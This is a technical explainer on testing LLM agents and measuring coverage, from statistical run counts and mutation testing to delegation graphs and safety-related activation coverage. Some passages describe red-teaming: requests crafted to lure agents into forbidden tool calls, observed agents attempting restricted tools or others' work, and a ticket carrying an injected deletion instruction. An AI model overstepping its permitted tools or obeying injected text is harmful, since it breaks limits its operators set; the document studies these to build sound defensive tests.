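Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports Anthropic's position on the kits. Anthropic donated the MCP project to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the policy, the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and neither side of the connection is protected against a malicious counterpart. If one side can only crash the other over stdio, the tester should report an ordinary bug, but if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote transport, the crash can count as a security vulnerability.

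Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a developer configuring a server on their own laptop. It is much weaker for an application like GPT Researcher, where the person entering the command may not own the computer that runs it. In that case the application has failed, whether or not the kit has. The test plan should therefore specify who may choose a launch command.

### How many runs are enough

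Even when testers agree on what counts as a failure, one run of a test isn't enough to judge an agent, because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in agents as a distribution of acceptable results rather than one expected output. The tester therefore has to estimate how often the agent fails.

In the earlier example, the tester needed 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least once a fault that appears in 2% of runs. If the fault appears in 5% of runs, 59 are enough, because the chance of missing it in all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%.

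The same reasoning limits what a test with no failures can show. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this bound. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean 100 wrong deletions a day.

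These calculations assume that the agent doesn't change and that the runs are independent. Bhardwaj points out that a provider may update the model during a test, or make the agent look more consistent than it is by returning saved answers to identical requests. The bound also applies only to the requests tested, so three hundred clean runs of one request are little evidence about how the agent handles another.

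### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Doing a fixed number of runs wastes money if the answer is clear early. But recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stopping at the first good result raises the chance of passing a bad agent. Sequential testing accounts for the repeated checks in advance.

Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs from one that succeeds in 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one. The harness keeps a running score:

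```
score = 0
after each run:
    if it passed: score = score + ln(0.80 / 0.90)   (about -0.118)
    if it failed: score = score + ln(0.20 / 0.10)   (about +0.693)
    if score <= ln(0.10 / 0.95): stop, PASS         (about -2.25)
    if score >= ln(0.90 / 0.05): stop, FAIL         (about +2.89)
```

One failure cancels about six successes. Twenty successes in a row end the test with a pass, and five failures in a row end it with a fail. Most tests take longer. The average is about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, and about 80 runs if it is 85%.

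Bhardwaj's worked example for these settings gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test, while a sequential test averages 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one. The paper's formulas give about 190, 54 and 54. Sequential testing still saves many runs, but it doesn't detect the bad agent as quickly as the example suggests.

It also needs many runs to rule out rare failures. With the same error limits, a test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1% needs at least 249 runs to reach a pass, even if none of them fails.

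### AgentAssay's verdicts and coverage ratios

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's open-source testing framework, uses these statistics to check whether a change has made an agent worse. The tester chooses a minimum success rate, and AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate. It returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

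For example, suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The interval starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs, the lower end reaches 85% and the agent passes.

When AgentAssay compares a new version with an old one, it reports a failure only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum that the tester sets. It also corrects for running many tests, because 50 uncorrected comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. A failed test blocks the new version, while an inconclusive result goes to a person.

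AgentAssay also calculates five coverage ratios. The support-desk figures in this table are invented:

| Ratio | What it measures | Support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools used, out of all available tools | 2 of 2 = 1.00 |
| Decision path | Different sequences of actions and tools, out of an estimated total | 12 of 18 = 0.67 |
| State | Different simplified states, on a curve that approaches 1 | 40 states = 0.55 |
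| Boundary | Tool parameters tried at or near an extreme value | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |
| Model | Language models tested, out of those the agent should support | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |

AgentAssay estimates the unknown total number of possible paths from how many paths appeared only once and how many appeared only twice. This method comes from ecology and is related to Good-Turing estimation. In the example, six of the 12 paths appeared once and three appeared twice, which gives an estimate of 12 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 18.

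The state ratio is 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of different states and λ is the number the tester expects. In the example, λ is 50, and doubling it would reduce the ratio from 0.55 to 0.33 without any change in the tests.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five ratios, here 0.57. If any ratio is zero, the overall score is zero, so a test suite that tests no extreme values scores zero even if its tool coverage is good.

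AgentAssay can also test the test suite by deliberately changing the agent's prompt, tools, model or context. If the suite's results don't change significantly, the suite may be too weak to detect that kind of fault.

### What AgentAssay's savings measure

Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run. The experiments used much cheaper agents in online shopping, customer support and programming. They comprised 7,605 runs on five models and cost $227 in total. A comparison on four of the models produced these averages:

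| Method | New runs | Cost per check | Saving | Reported detection power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | – | 0 |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0 |
| With behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 0.86 |
| With an adjusted budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 79.7% | 0.86 |
| Full system, using recorded traces | 0 | $0 | 100% | 0.94 |

A behavioural fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as how often it used each tool, how long the output was and what it cost. Comparing fingerprints can reveal a change even if the agent still completes its task. The adjusted budget sets the number of runs according to how much the agent's behaviour varies.

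Sequential testing achieved its 78% saving in an easy case. Every run passed, so the test stopped after 22 runs each time. An agent with a success rate closer to the minimum would need more runs.

The detection figures are much weaker evidence. Bhardwaj doesn't describe any change to the agents that the fingerprints were supposed to detect, and tests with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. Some of the reported detections could therefore be false alarms. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In its text, the power of fingerprinting is 0.79 and that of the full system is 0.98.

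Another problem is that many of the comparison's repetitions can't have used fresh runs. The comparison had 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and scenario. The fixed method alone would have needed 25,000 fresh runs for this, more than three times the number in the whole study.

The 100% saving doesn't apply to a new version of an agent because, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a regression test needs runs of that version. Traces recorded from the old version can show which tools it used or whether it broke a rule, and they can serve as a baseline. The experiments included no known faults, so they can't show whether higher coverage ratios help testers find more faults.

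### Reproducing and minimising a failure

Once a test has failed, the tester needs to reproduce the failure and find its cause. Replaying the model's recorded responses in a restored environment lets the tester investigate the scaffold and tools without paying for live calls.

The next step is to minimise the test by removing everything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure. If a failing sequence has 40 messages, the harness can remove half of them and run the rest. If the same failure occurs, it keeps the shorter version. Otherwise it restores those messages and tries removing others, in smaller and smaller groups. When only ordinary software is involved, one run is usually enough to judge each attempt.

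With a live model, one clean run doesn't prove that the removed part was necessary. If the original test fails in 40% of runs, six clean runs give about 95% confidence that a shorter version fails less often. If it fails in only 5%, each attempt to shorten it may need 59 runs. Twenty such attempts would take up to 1,180 runs, or about $47 and six and a half hours at the 4 cents and 20 seconds per run assumed earlier.

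The harness should also check that the shorter version fails in the same way, for example by deleting the same ticket, and then measure its failure rate again. A shorter version that fails in 1% of runs still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs, so the tester might keep it without noticing that the removed part had made the fault much more common.

Testing one decision at a time often takes less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose the agent reads a ticket and then wrongly calls `delete_ticket`. The harness can send the model the exact conversation from before that call many times and count how often the model requests the deletion. Each attempt takes one model call, and the tester can remove parts of the ticket to see which parts affect the rate.

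An earlier mistake may have caused the visible one. For example, an agent may delete the wrong ticket at step 9 because it confused two identifiers at step 4. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes *Who&When*, a collection of human-annotated failed runs used to compare three ways for a model to find the step that caused the failure: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the part of the log to search. The tester can check the model's answer by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the rest of the conversation. If the failure rate doesn't fall, the cause is probably elsewhere.

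## Measuring coverage of code, tools and delegation paths

When every test passes, the agent may work, or the tests may never have run the faulty part. Testers distinguish these cases by measuring coverage, the share of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised. They can list many of these items in advance, including the lines of an agent's scaffold, the tools each agent may call, the routes by which one agent hands work to another, the fields in the message schemas and the states of the protocol.

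### Lines, branches and mutants

Suppose the support-desk scaffold sends every tool call through this function:

```python
def run_tool(call, session):
    if call.name not in session.allowed_tools:
        return error("tool not allowed")
    args = json.loads(call.arguments)
    if call.name == "delete_ticket" and not session.confirmed:
        return error("ask the user to confirm")
    return TOOLS[call.name](**args)
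```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they exercise. The body of this function has six lines, and its two `if` statements have two outcomes each, which makes four branches.

A developer writes three tests with a scripted model, in a session where the user hasn't confirmed anything:

- **Search:** The model requests `search_tickets`, and the test checks that the reply contains a ticket.
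- **Forbidden tool:** The model requests a tool that isn't allowed, and the test checks for an error.
- **Deletion:** The model requests `delete_ticket`, and the test checks that the function returns a reply.

The search test alone runs four of the six lines and two of the four branches. All three tests together run every line and branch. But the deletion test would still pass if the function deleted the ticket without asking, because a successful deletion also returns a reply.

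Mutation testing exposes this weakness. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Here are five mutants of `run_tool`:

| Change | Tests that fail |
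|---|---|
| `not in` becomes `in` | Search, forbidden tool |
| `==` becomes `!=` | Search |
| `and` becomes `or` | Search |
| `not` before `session.confirmed` disappears | None |
| `"delete_ticket"` becomes a different word | None |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If the deletion test also checked that the ticket still exists, it would kill the other two mutants, raising the score to 100%.

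Even then, the function has a serious fault. `session.confirmed` records that the user confirmed a deletion, but not which one. If the user agrees to delete T-1042 and the model then requests the deletion of T-1050, the function deletes T-1050. None of these measures can reveal the missing check, because they count only code that exists.

### How thoroughly developers test scaffolds

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents. It focuses on scaffold code that depends on the model's output. This includes every line of `run_tool`, because `call` comes from the model, but not code that loads settings at start-up.

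To find code that depends on model output, the analysis program marks each place where the scaffold calls a model. It then follows the model's reply through assignments, object fields, function arguments and return values, and marks code that runs only when the reply meets some condition. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. On average, 22% of a project's lines and 32% of its branches depended on model output, so this code has more branches per line than the rest.

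The results for this code varied enormously:

| Agent | Lines | Branches | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

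No test ran the changed code in 38.36% of the mutants. In another 25.92%, tests ran the changed code but missed the deliberate fault. Tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the faults they reached.

Model-dependent code isn't clearly worse tested than the rest. Average line coverage was slightly higher across whole projects (49.48%) than in model-dependent code, but average branch coverage was lower (36.84%). The averages also weight every project equally, although OpenClaw has about 851,000 lines of code and SWE-agent has fewer than 13,000.

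A large number of tests doesn't guarantee high coverage. OpenHands has 2,646 tests and Kimi Code has 595, for codebases of roughly similar size. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's higher coverage to reusable test components, such as fake models that return replies with all the required fields and local servers that imitate a model provider. They based this explanation on inspecting the code, mainly comparing Kimi Code with OpenClaw, so it is plausible but untested.

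In a sample of 700 conditions in model-dependent code, tests exercised every outcome of about 26% and no outcome of about 50%. Conditions that handle tool calls had the highest share of any group with every outcome exercised, at 63 of 165 (38%). The share was only 14 of 98 (14%) for conditions in orchestration code, which controls how agents and steps follow one another.

Tool calls are probably easier to test because they have schemas, so a developer can write one valid call and change a field at a time. Testing whether a coordinator hands a task to a person after two failed attempts takes more setup, because the test first has to create two failures, a matching conversation history and an agent in the right state. Conditions that apply a policy are consistent with this explanation, since a test can often replace the policy function with one that returns yes or no. Tests exercised every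 outcome of half of the policy conditions.

### HarnessTester and contracts between components

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which generates tests for model-dependent scaffold code. Its main idea is that tests should respect contracts, the rules about what one component can rely on from another. For example, `run_tool` requires `call.arguments` to be JSON text. If a generated test passes a Python dictionary instead, `json.loads` crashes, and the test reports a fault that can't occur if the rest of the scaffold always passes text.

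HarnessTester searches for model-dependent code that no test has run and prompts a language model to write a test for it. The prompt includes general rules for respecting contracts. While writing the test, the model can request the definition of any class or function in the project, so it can build valid objects without guessing their fields. HarnessTester then runs the test and refines it.

With GPT-5-mini and two hours per project, the tool with contract support raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points, almost twice the gain of the same tool without it. The gains were much smaller on OpenClaw, the largest project, where the mutation score rose by only 0.39 points.

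Higher coverage is useful only if the new tests find faults, so Xiong and colleagues also ran the tools on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. HarnessTester detected 43 of them, compared with 15 without contract support and 2 for the best general-purpose test generator. These detection rates are low, given that every tool received the location of the faulty code. Contract support also reduced the share of false alarms among apparent detections, from 5 of 20 to 7 of 50.

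HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Of these 88, 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77. Generating the tests cost about $82, not counting the time people spent inspecting failures.

One of the new bugs shows how a fault can survive in code that tests already run. Browser Use, a web-browsing agent, saves a history of its actions and replaces passwords and other secrets with a placeholder. The function that cleaned lists handled text and dictionaries inside a list but left inner lists unchanged, so a secret in an inner list was saved to the file in plain text. A test using a list with no inner lists would have run the function and passed.

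### A graph of agents, tools and delegations

Code coverage doesn't show which agents have used which tools, because agents may call all their tools through one function, such as `run_tool`. Kahani and Bagherzadeh derive their coverage targets from a workflow's declared structure. They represent it as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. The edges record which tools each agent is allowed or forbidden to use, and which agents can delegate to each other.

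Their main example is an airline's customer-service workflow from OpenAI's agent development kit. A triage agent receives every request and passes it to a specialist. The FAQ agent may use a lookup tool, and the seat-booking agent may use a tool that changes a passenger's seat. Both specialists can hand the conversation back. The graph gives 13 obligations, each of which needs evidence from a test:

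| Kind | Obligations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | Triage, FAQ, seat booking | 3 |
| Allowed tools | FAQ agent uses lookup; seat-booking agent uses seat change | 2 |
| Restricted tools | Triage agent with lookup; triage agent with seat change; FAQ agent with seat change; seat-booking agent with lookup | 4 |
| Delegations | Triage to FAQ and back; triage to seat booking and back | 4 |

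Coverage is calculated separately for each kind:

Cov(*X*, *O*, *W*) = |{ω ∈ *O* : *W*(*x*, ω) for some *x* ∈ *X*}| / |*O*|

Here *X* is the set of tests, *O* is the set of obligations of one kind, and *W*(*x*, ω) is true if the trace of test *x* contains evidence for obligation ω. If a workflow has no obligations of a given kind, coverage of that kind counts as 100%.

Suppose a customer asks for a different seat in one test and about baggage in another. In each, the triage agent delegates to the right specialist, who uses the right tool and answers the customer. The two tests cover all three agents, both allowed tools and two of the four delegations, but none of the restrictions. That is 7 of the 13 obligations, although an ordinary benchmark would report a 100% success rate.

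This measure is finer than the tool ratio in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, which counts a tool as used no matter which agent called it. A tool that three agents may use creates three obligations in the graph, one for each agent.

### Why the absence of a forbidden call isn't coverage

In the baggage test, the FAQ agent never tries to change a seat, but nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to try, so the test doesn't show whether the restriction works. If the absence of a call counted as coverage, a test suite containing only the message "hello" could cover all four restrictions.

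Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require explicit evidence, such as an attempted call, a refusal or a rejection by the scaffold. To produce it, they had a language model write requests that might lead an agent to use a forbidden tool, without naming the tool. They gave the model up to five attempts per obligation and showed it the trace of each failed attempt before the next. They used the same procedure to look for allowed tool calls and delegations.

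Across ten workflows, the paper's abstract reports 54 of 75 allowed tool connections and 36 of 48 delegations, but its results table gives 45 of 65 and 31 of 41. The table is probably right, because only its figures fit the paper's total of 403 obligations. The success rates are similar either way, at about 70% for tool connections and 75% for delegations.

Most of the misses had identifiable causes. Tests usually succeeded when the target was one delegation away, but often failed when it was further away or when two specialists had similar roles. An investment workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tools in the table. Many of the items counted as its tools were delegations that the test program couldn't call, so some of those misses came from how coverage was measured.

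For restricted tools, the tests produced 23 attempted violations from 248 connections, a figure the paper reports consistently. For example, in a financial-research workflow, a request for one complete answer with verification could lead the planner to attempt the verifier's work itself. A low number of attempted violations is good, whereas a low number of allowed calls indicates a gap in the tests.

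The count of 23 leaves out some violations. One test tried to get the seat-booking agent to use the lookup tool, which neither it nor the triage agent was allowed to use. During that test, the triage agent called the tool. The study counted only violations by the agent-tool pair that each test targeted, so it recorded none for this workflow. Under the coverage formula, the triage agent's attempt should have covered one of the four restrictions.

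The restrictions also appear to be inferred, covering every agent-tool pair that the developers hadn't allowed rather than only those they had explicitly prohibited. In all ten workflows, the allowed and restricted pairs add up to the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools. The harness supplied stand-ins that recorded calls to the restricted tools, so a violation may show what an agent would do if a configuration error exposed the tool to it, rather than a weakness in the original workflow.

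If a live model never tries to break a restriction, a test can cover that restriction with a scripted model that makes the FAQ agent request a seat change. The harness then checks that the scaffold refuses the request and that the seat stays the same. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, using GPT-4.1-mini, an older small model, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### Schema fields and replies

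*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) attributes 14 reported issues to mismatches between a tool's parameter schema and the inputs it received. To check whether tests would find such faults, a tester can use coverage measures designed for web services. *Restats* (2021), a coverage tool for those services, calculates the share of parameters that the tests use and the share of possible parameter values that they try. The share of values is meaningful for a field with five options, but not for `query` in the support desk, which accepts an unlimited number of strings.

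Counting the rules in the schema avoids this problem. `query` must be present and be a string. `limit` must be present, be a whole number, and fall between a minimum and a maximum, which count as separate rules. If `delete_ticket` requires a string called `ticket_id`, the two tools have eight rules. Testing each rule with one message that obeys it and one that breaks it gives 16 obligations. Ten calls are enough, because one valid call to each tool obeys all of that tool's rules, and only the eight violations need a call each.

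High input coverage is easy to achieve. In *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024), every test generator covered nearly 100% of parameters and parameter values, but none triggered all the documented status codes. Testers should therefore measure coverage of replies as well as inputs. When *WuppieFuzz* can't measure code coverage, it counts each combination of address, method and returned status.

For MCP, a similar measure would combine the tool's name with the kind of reply: a success, an `isError` result, a protocol error or a request for more input. A success reply alone doesn't show that the tool worked. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* lists five issues with tool logic, in which the software recorded an operation as successful but the operation didn't have its intended effect.

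MCP has many more rules than any one tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, counted 120 message and object types, 254 field constraints and 485 written rules in the 2025-11-25 version, and compared them with the code of the official Python and TypeScript software development kits (SDKs). In one case, the Python SDK accepted 1001 for a number that must be between 0 and 1.

In total, they confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Seven occur in both, so there are 25 different gaps. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite, which exposed none of these gaps. The suite's mandatory tests mostly send valid messages, so they rarely show whether a kit rejects invalid ones.

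Sun and colleagues also report coverage of 89% of field constraints for Python and 96% for TypeScript. Coverage here means the share of constraints they could match to a field in the kit, not the share that tests exercised, so these figures aren't comparable with the coverage of a test suite.

### Protocol states

A message with a valid format can still be wrong at a particular point in a conversation. Under MCP, a client may support requests for information through a form but not through a web link. A server that sends this client a request to open a link breaks the protocol, even if the message has all the right fields. To detect the fault, the harness has to record what the client declared it supports.

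Random messages rarely reach states deep in a conversation. *EVSEFuzz* (2026), a fuzzer for electric-vehicle charging protocols, uses text files that list the messages needed to reach each state. For A2A, the harness could use such a file to bring a task to the point where the remote agent asks for more input.

An A2A task can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for a login, completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A task that completes without interruption covers only three of these eight states. Covering all eight takes at least four tasks, because the last four states are terminal and a task can end in only one of them.

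A test suite can visit every state without testing every message in each one. If the harness can send a new message, ask for the task's status or request cancellation in each of eight states, there are 24 combinations to test. Lotfi and colleagues' model of the A2A specification would give a longer list. Some states depend on the remote agent's decisions, but a tester who controls that agent can use a scripted model to make it reject or fail a task on demand.

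The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has fewer protocol states to cover because it dropped the handshake and the session. If an application keeps state behind a handle, as MCP recommends, tests should cover a new handle, an expired one, one the server has already used up, and one from another user's conversation. The last case matters because a model may copy the wrong handle.

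### Faults that full structural coverage can miss

The seat-booking agent's allowed tool counts as covered even if the agent changes the wrong passenger's seat, because the graph records that the agent called the tool but not whether the arguments or the final answer were right.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's own experiment with faulty tools shows the same limit. When a tool returned malformed data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The test still passed because it checked only that the agent called the tool, didn't crash, gave a substantial reply and didn't reveal the raw error.

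Separate tests can also cover every connection but miss a combination that causes a failure. For example, an agent might delete the wrong ticket only after another agent has returned results from an unfinished search. Some fuzzers for agents partly address this by using new sequences of tool calls as feedback to guide testing.

The same tool may also be reachable by several routes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had overlapping routes to similar powers, where a safeguard on one route might not protect another. These overlaps are possible problems that have not been confirmed as vulnerabilities. In the support desk, deletion might require confirmation in a chat but not in a scheduled job, and the graph would count both as the same connection.

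Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of the projects, but tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight. Structural coverage wouldn't reveal this gap, because an agent that searches for "refund" uses the same tool connection whether the ticket it finds contains a complaint or an instruction to delete other tickets.

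## Why coverage is hard to define for the language model

A language model runs much the same code on both of those tickets, and on any other text. After the first request, a thousand more will add little branch coverage, although the agent may behave differently each time.

A coverage percentage also needs a denominator. The support-desk server has two tools and `run_tool` has four branches, so a tester can say what full coverage of either would mean, but nobody can list everything the model might do. If it is asked about a double charge, the model might search for the ticket, apologise, promise a refund that the company doesn't offer, or delete the ticket, and it can word each reply in countless ways. A tester can sort the replies into groups, but the percentage then depends on which groups the tester chooses.

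Researchers have proposed many measures to replace branch coverage, some based on numbers inside the model and others on what the agent does. Among test suites of the same size, a good measure should be higher for those that find more faults. The suites have to be the same size because a larger one usually finds more faults and covers more by any measure. A good measure should also be hard to raise by adding useless tests.

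### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the best-known internal measure. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one output. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output is above a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the tests activate:

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

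Here *T* is the set of tests, *N* is the set of neurons, out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on test *x*, and *t* is the threshold. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 87.5%.

The paper's printed formula has "for all" in place of "for some", so a neuron would count as covered only if every test activated it, and extra tests could never raise the coverage. This contradicts the paper's own description. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing neural networks, counts a neuron as covered if at least one test activates it.

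Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage by comparing it with code coverage. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Neuron coverage could therefore still distinguish between test suites that all reached full code coverage.

Their tool, also called DeepXplore, generates tests as well as measuring them. It needs several networks that do the same job. Suppose they all classify an image as a car. DeepXplore changes the image step by step to increase this score:

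Σ*ₖ*≠*ⱼ* *F*ₖ(*x*)[car] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[car] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[car] is network *k*'s confidence that image *x* shows a car. The first two terms favour images that one network, *j*, stops recognising as a car while the others still do. The last term favours images that activate neuron *n*, which no earlier test has activated. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. If the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left, but when the image became slightly darker, it steered right and into a guardrail.

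DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its inputs achieved on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But its score directly rewards disagreement between networks, so it could find many errors even if neuron coverage contributed nothing. These results alone are therefore weak evidence that neuron coverage helps find errors.

### DeepGauge and TensorFuzz

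A single threshold is crude, because a neuron counts as covered after one test even if its output can take very different values. Ma and colleagues' *DeepGauge* (2018) proposed finer measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection | Parts of each neuron's normal range that the tests reach |
| Boundary | Outputs above or below the normal range |
| Strong activation | Outputs above the normal range only |
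| Top-*k* neurons | Neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test |
| Top-*k* patterns | Different combinations of most active neurons |

A neuron's normal range runs from its lowest to its highest output on the training data. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 and the tester divides it into five equal parts. Tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 from this neuron reach two of the five, so its coverage is 40%. An output of 12 would count towards boundary coverage because it is outside the range.

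The first three measures need the range of every neuron over the whole training set. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as impractical for language models with billions of parameters. Most testers also don't have the training data.

Odena, Olsson and colleagues' *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied fuzzing to neural networks. For each input, the fuzzer records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers and compares it with the most similar list from earlier inputs. If the distance between the two lists exceeds a set threshold, the fuzzer keeps the new input as a seed. This gives the fuzzer feedback without requiring a total to measure coverage against. But the tester has to choose the threshold, and a low enough threshold makes almost every input count as new.

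### The case against neuron coverage

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) compared sets of natural inputs, which nobody had altered to fool the network, and found no strong correlation between a set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. The paper argued that high-coverage tools find errors mainly because they search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small alterations chosen to cause a mistake. DeepXplore's score is consistent with this explanation.

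In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a test suite better. They added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity to existing methods for generating adversarial inputs. In the resulting test suites, higher neuron coverage went with fewer exposed errors, less natural-looking inputs, and answers spread less evenly over the possible classes. This suggests that aiming for neuron coverage may make a test suite worse.

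Later researchers mostly responded by designing other internal measures. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) accepts that high coverage doesn't show that a testing method is effective, but still bases its own method on neurons. Another measure, NLC, is based on how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, rather than on individual neurons.

Neuron coverage does no better on language models. Wei and colleagues measured it on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. An ordinary suite of harmful requests already activated 99% to 100% of the neurons, which left almost no room for further tests to raise the figure.

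### How RACC finds its directions

Wei and colleagues propose measuring only the part of a model's internal activity that relates to safety. Their method, RACC, uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. It works in four steps:

1. The tester collects about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested. This is the calibration set.
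2. The model processes each prompt, and RACC records the hidden state at a middle layer.
3. RACC subtracts the average hidden state, then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions in which the states vary most.
4. For each test prompt, RACC calculates how far the hidden state lies along each direction.

The formula for the last step is

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ₀)

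where *h*(*x*) is the hidden state for prompt *x*, μ₀ is the average over the calibration set, and *v*ⱼ is direction *j*. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (2, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a prompt's hidden state is (8, 9), the prompt scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.

RACC turns these scores into six coverage ratios. Three of them use 32 clusters, which are groups of similar calibration prompts, or pairs of directions:

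| Ratio | What must happen for an item to count |
|---|---|
| Safety features | A prompt scores above 5 on the direction |
| Top features | The direction is one of a prompt's two strongest |
| Feature intensity | A prompt's score falls in one of ten bands for the direction |
| Clusters | A prompt is closer to this cluster's centre than to any other |
| Pairs | A prompt scores above 2.5 on both of two directions |
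| Cluster boundaries | A prompt is closest to this cluster but more than 8 from its centre |

These ratios have clear denominators, such as 64 directions, 32 clusters or 2,016 pairs, but the denominators all come from the tester's calibration set. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues gave RACC calibration prompts from two categories of harm and test prompts from two others. The combined score was about 25% lower than when the categories matched. If the calibration set contains nothing about deleting records, high coverage is little evidence that deletion was tested.

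The directions also may not match ideas that a person would recognise. Principal component analysis finds how the harmful prompts differ from one another, and they may differ partly in topic or writing style. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a ratio that counts only high positive scores may leave out prompts with large negative scores.

### What raises a RACC score

Wei and colleagues started with a plain suite of harmful prompts and added different kinds of prompt to it. They compared the average change in RACC's six ratios with the average change in five neuron measures, across the three models and two benchmarks:

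| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Harmless prompts raised the neuron average more than anything else, so a tester could raise it by adding harmless questions, such as ones about cooking. RACC is much harder to inflate this way. Rewording prompts can still inflate it, since reworded copies on ORBench produced more than half the gain that new harmful prompts did.

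The difference also matters when a tester has too many prompts to run. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues used each measure to rank batches of candidate prompts, half of which were useless because they were harmless or reworded copies, and kept the top half. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected by RACC's combined score were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures. The neuron measures did worse than random selection, which would give about 50%.

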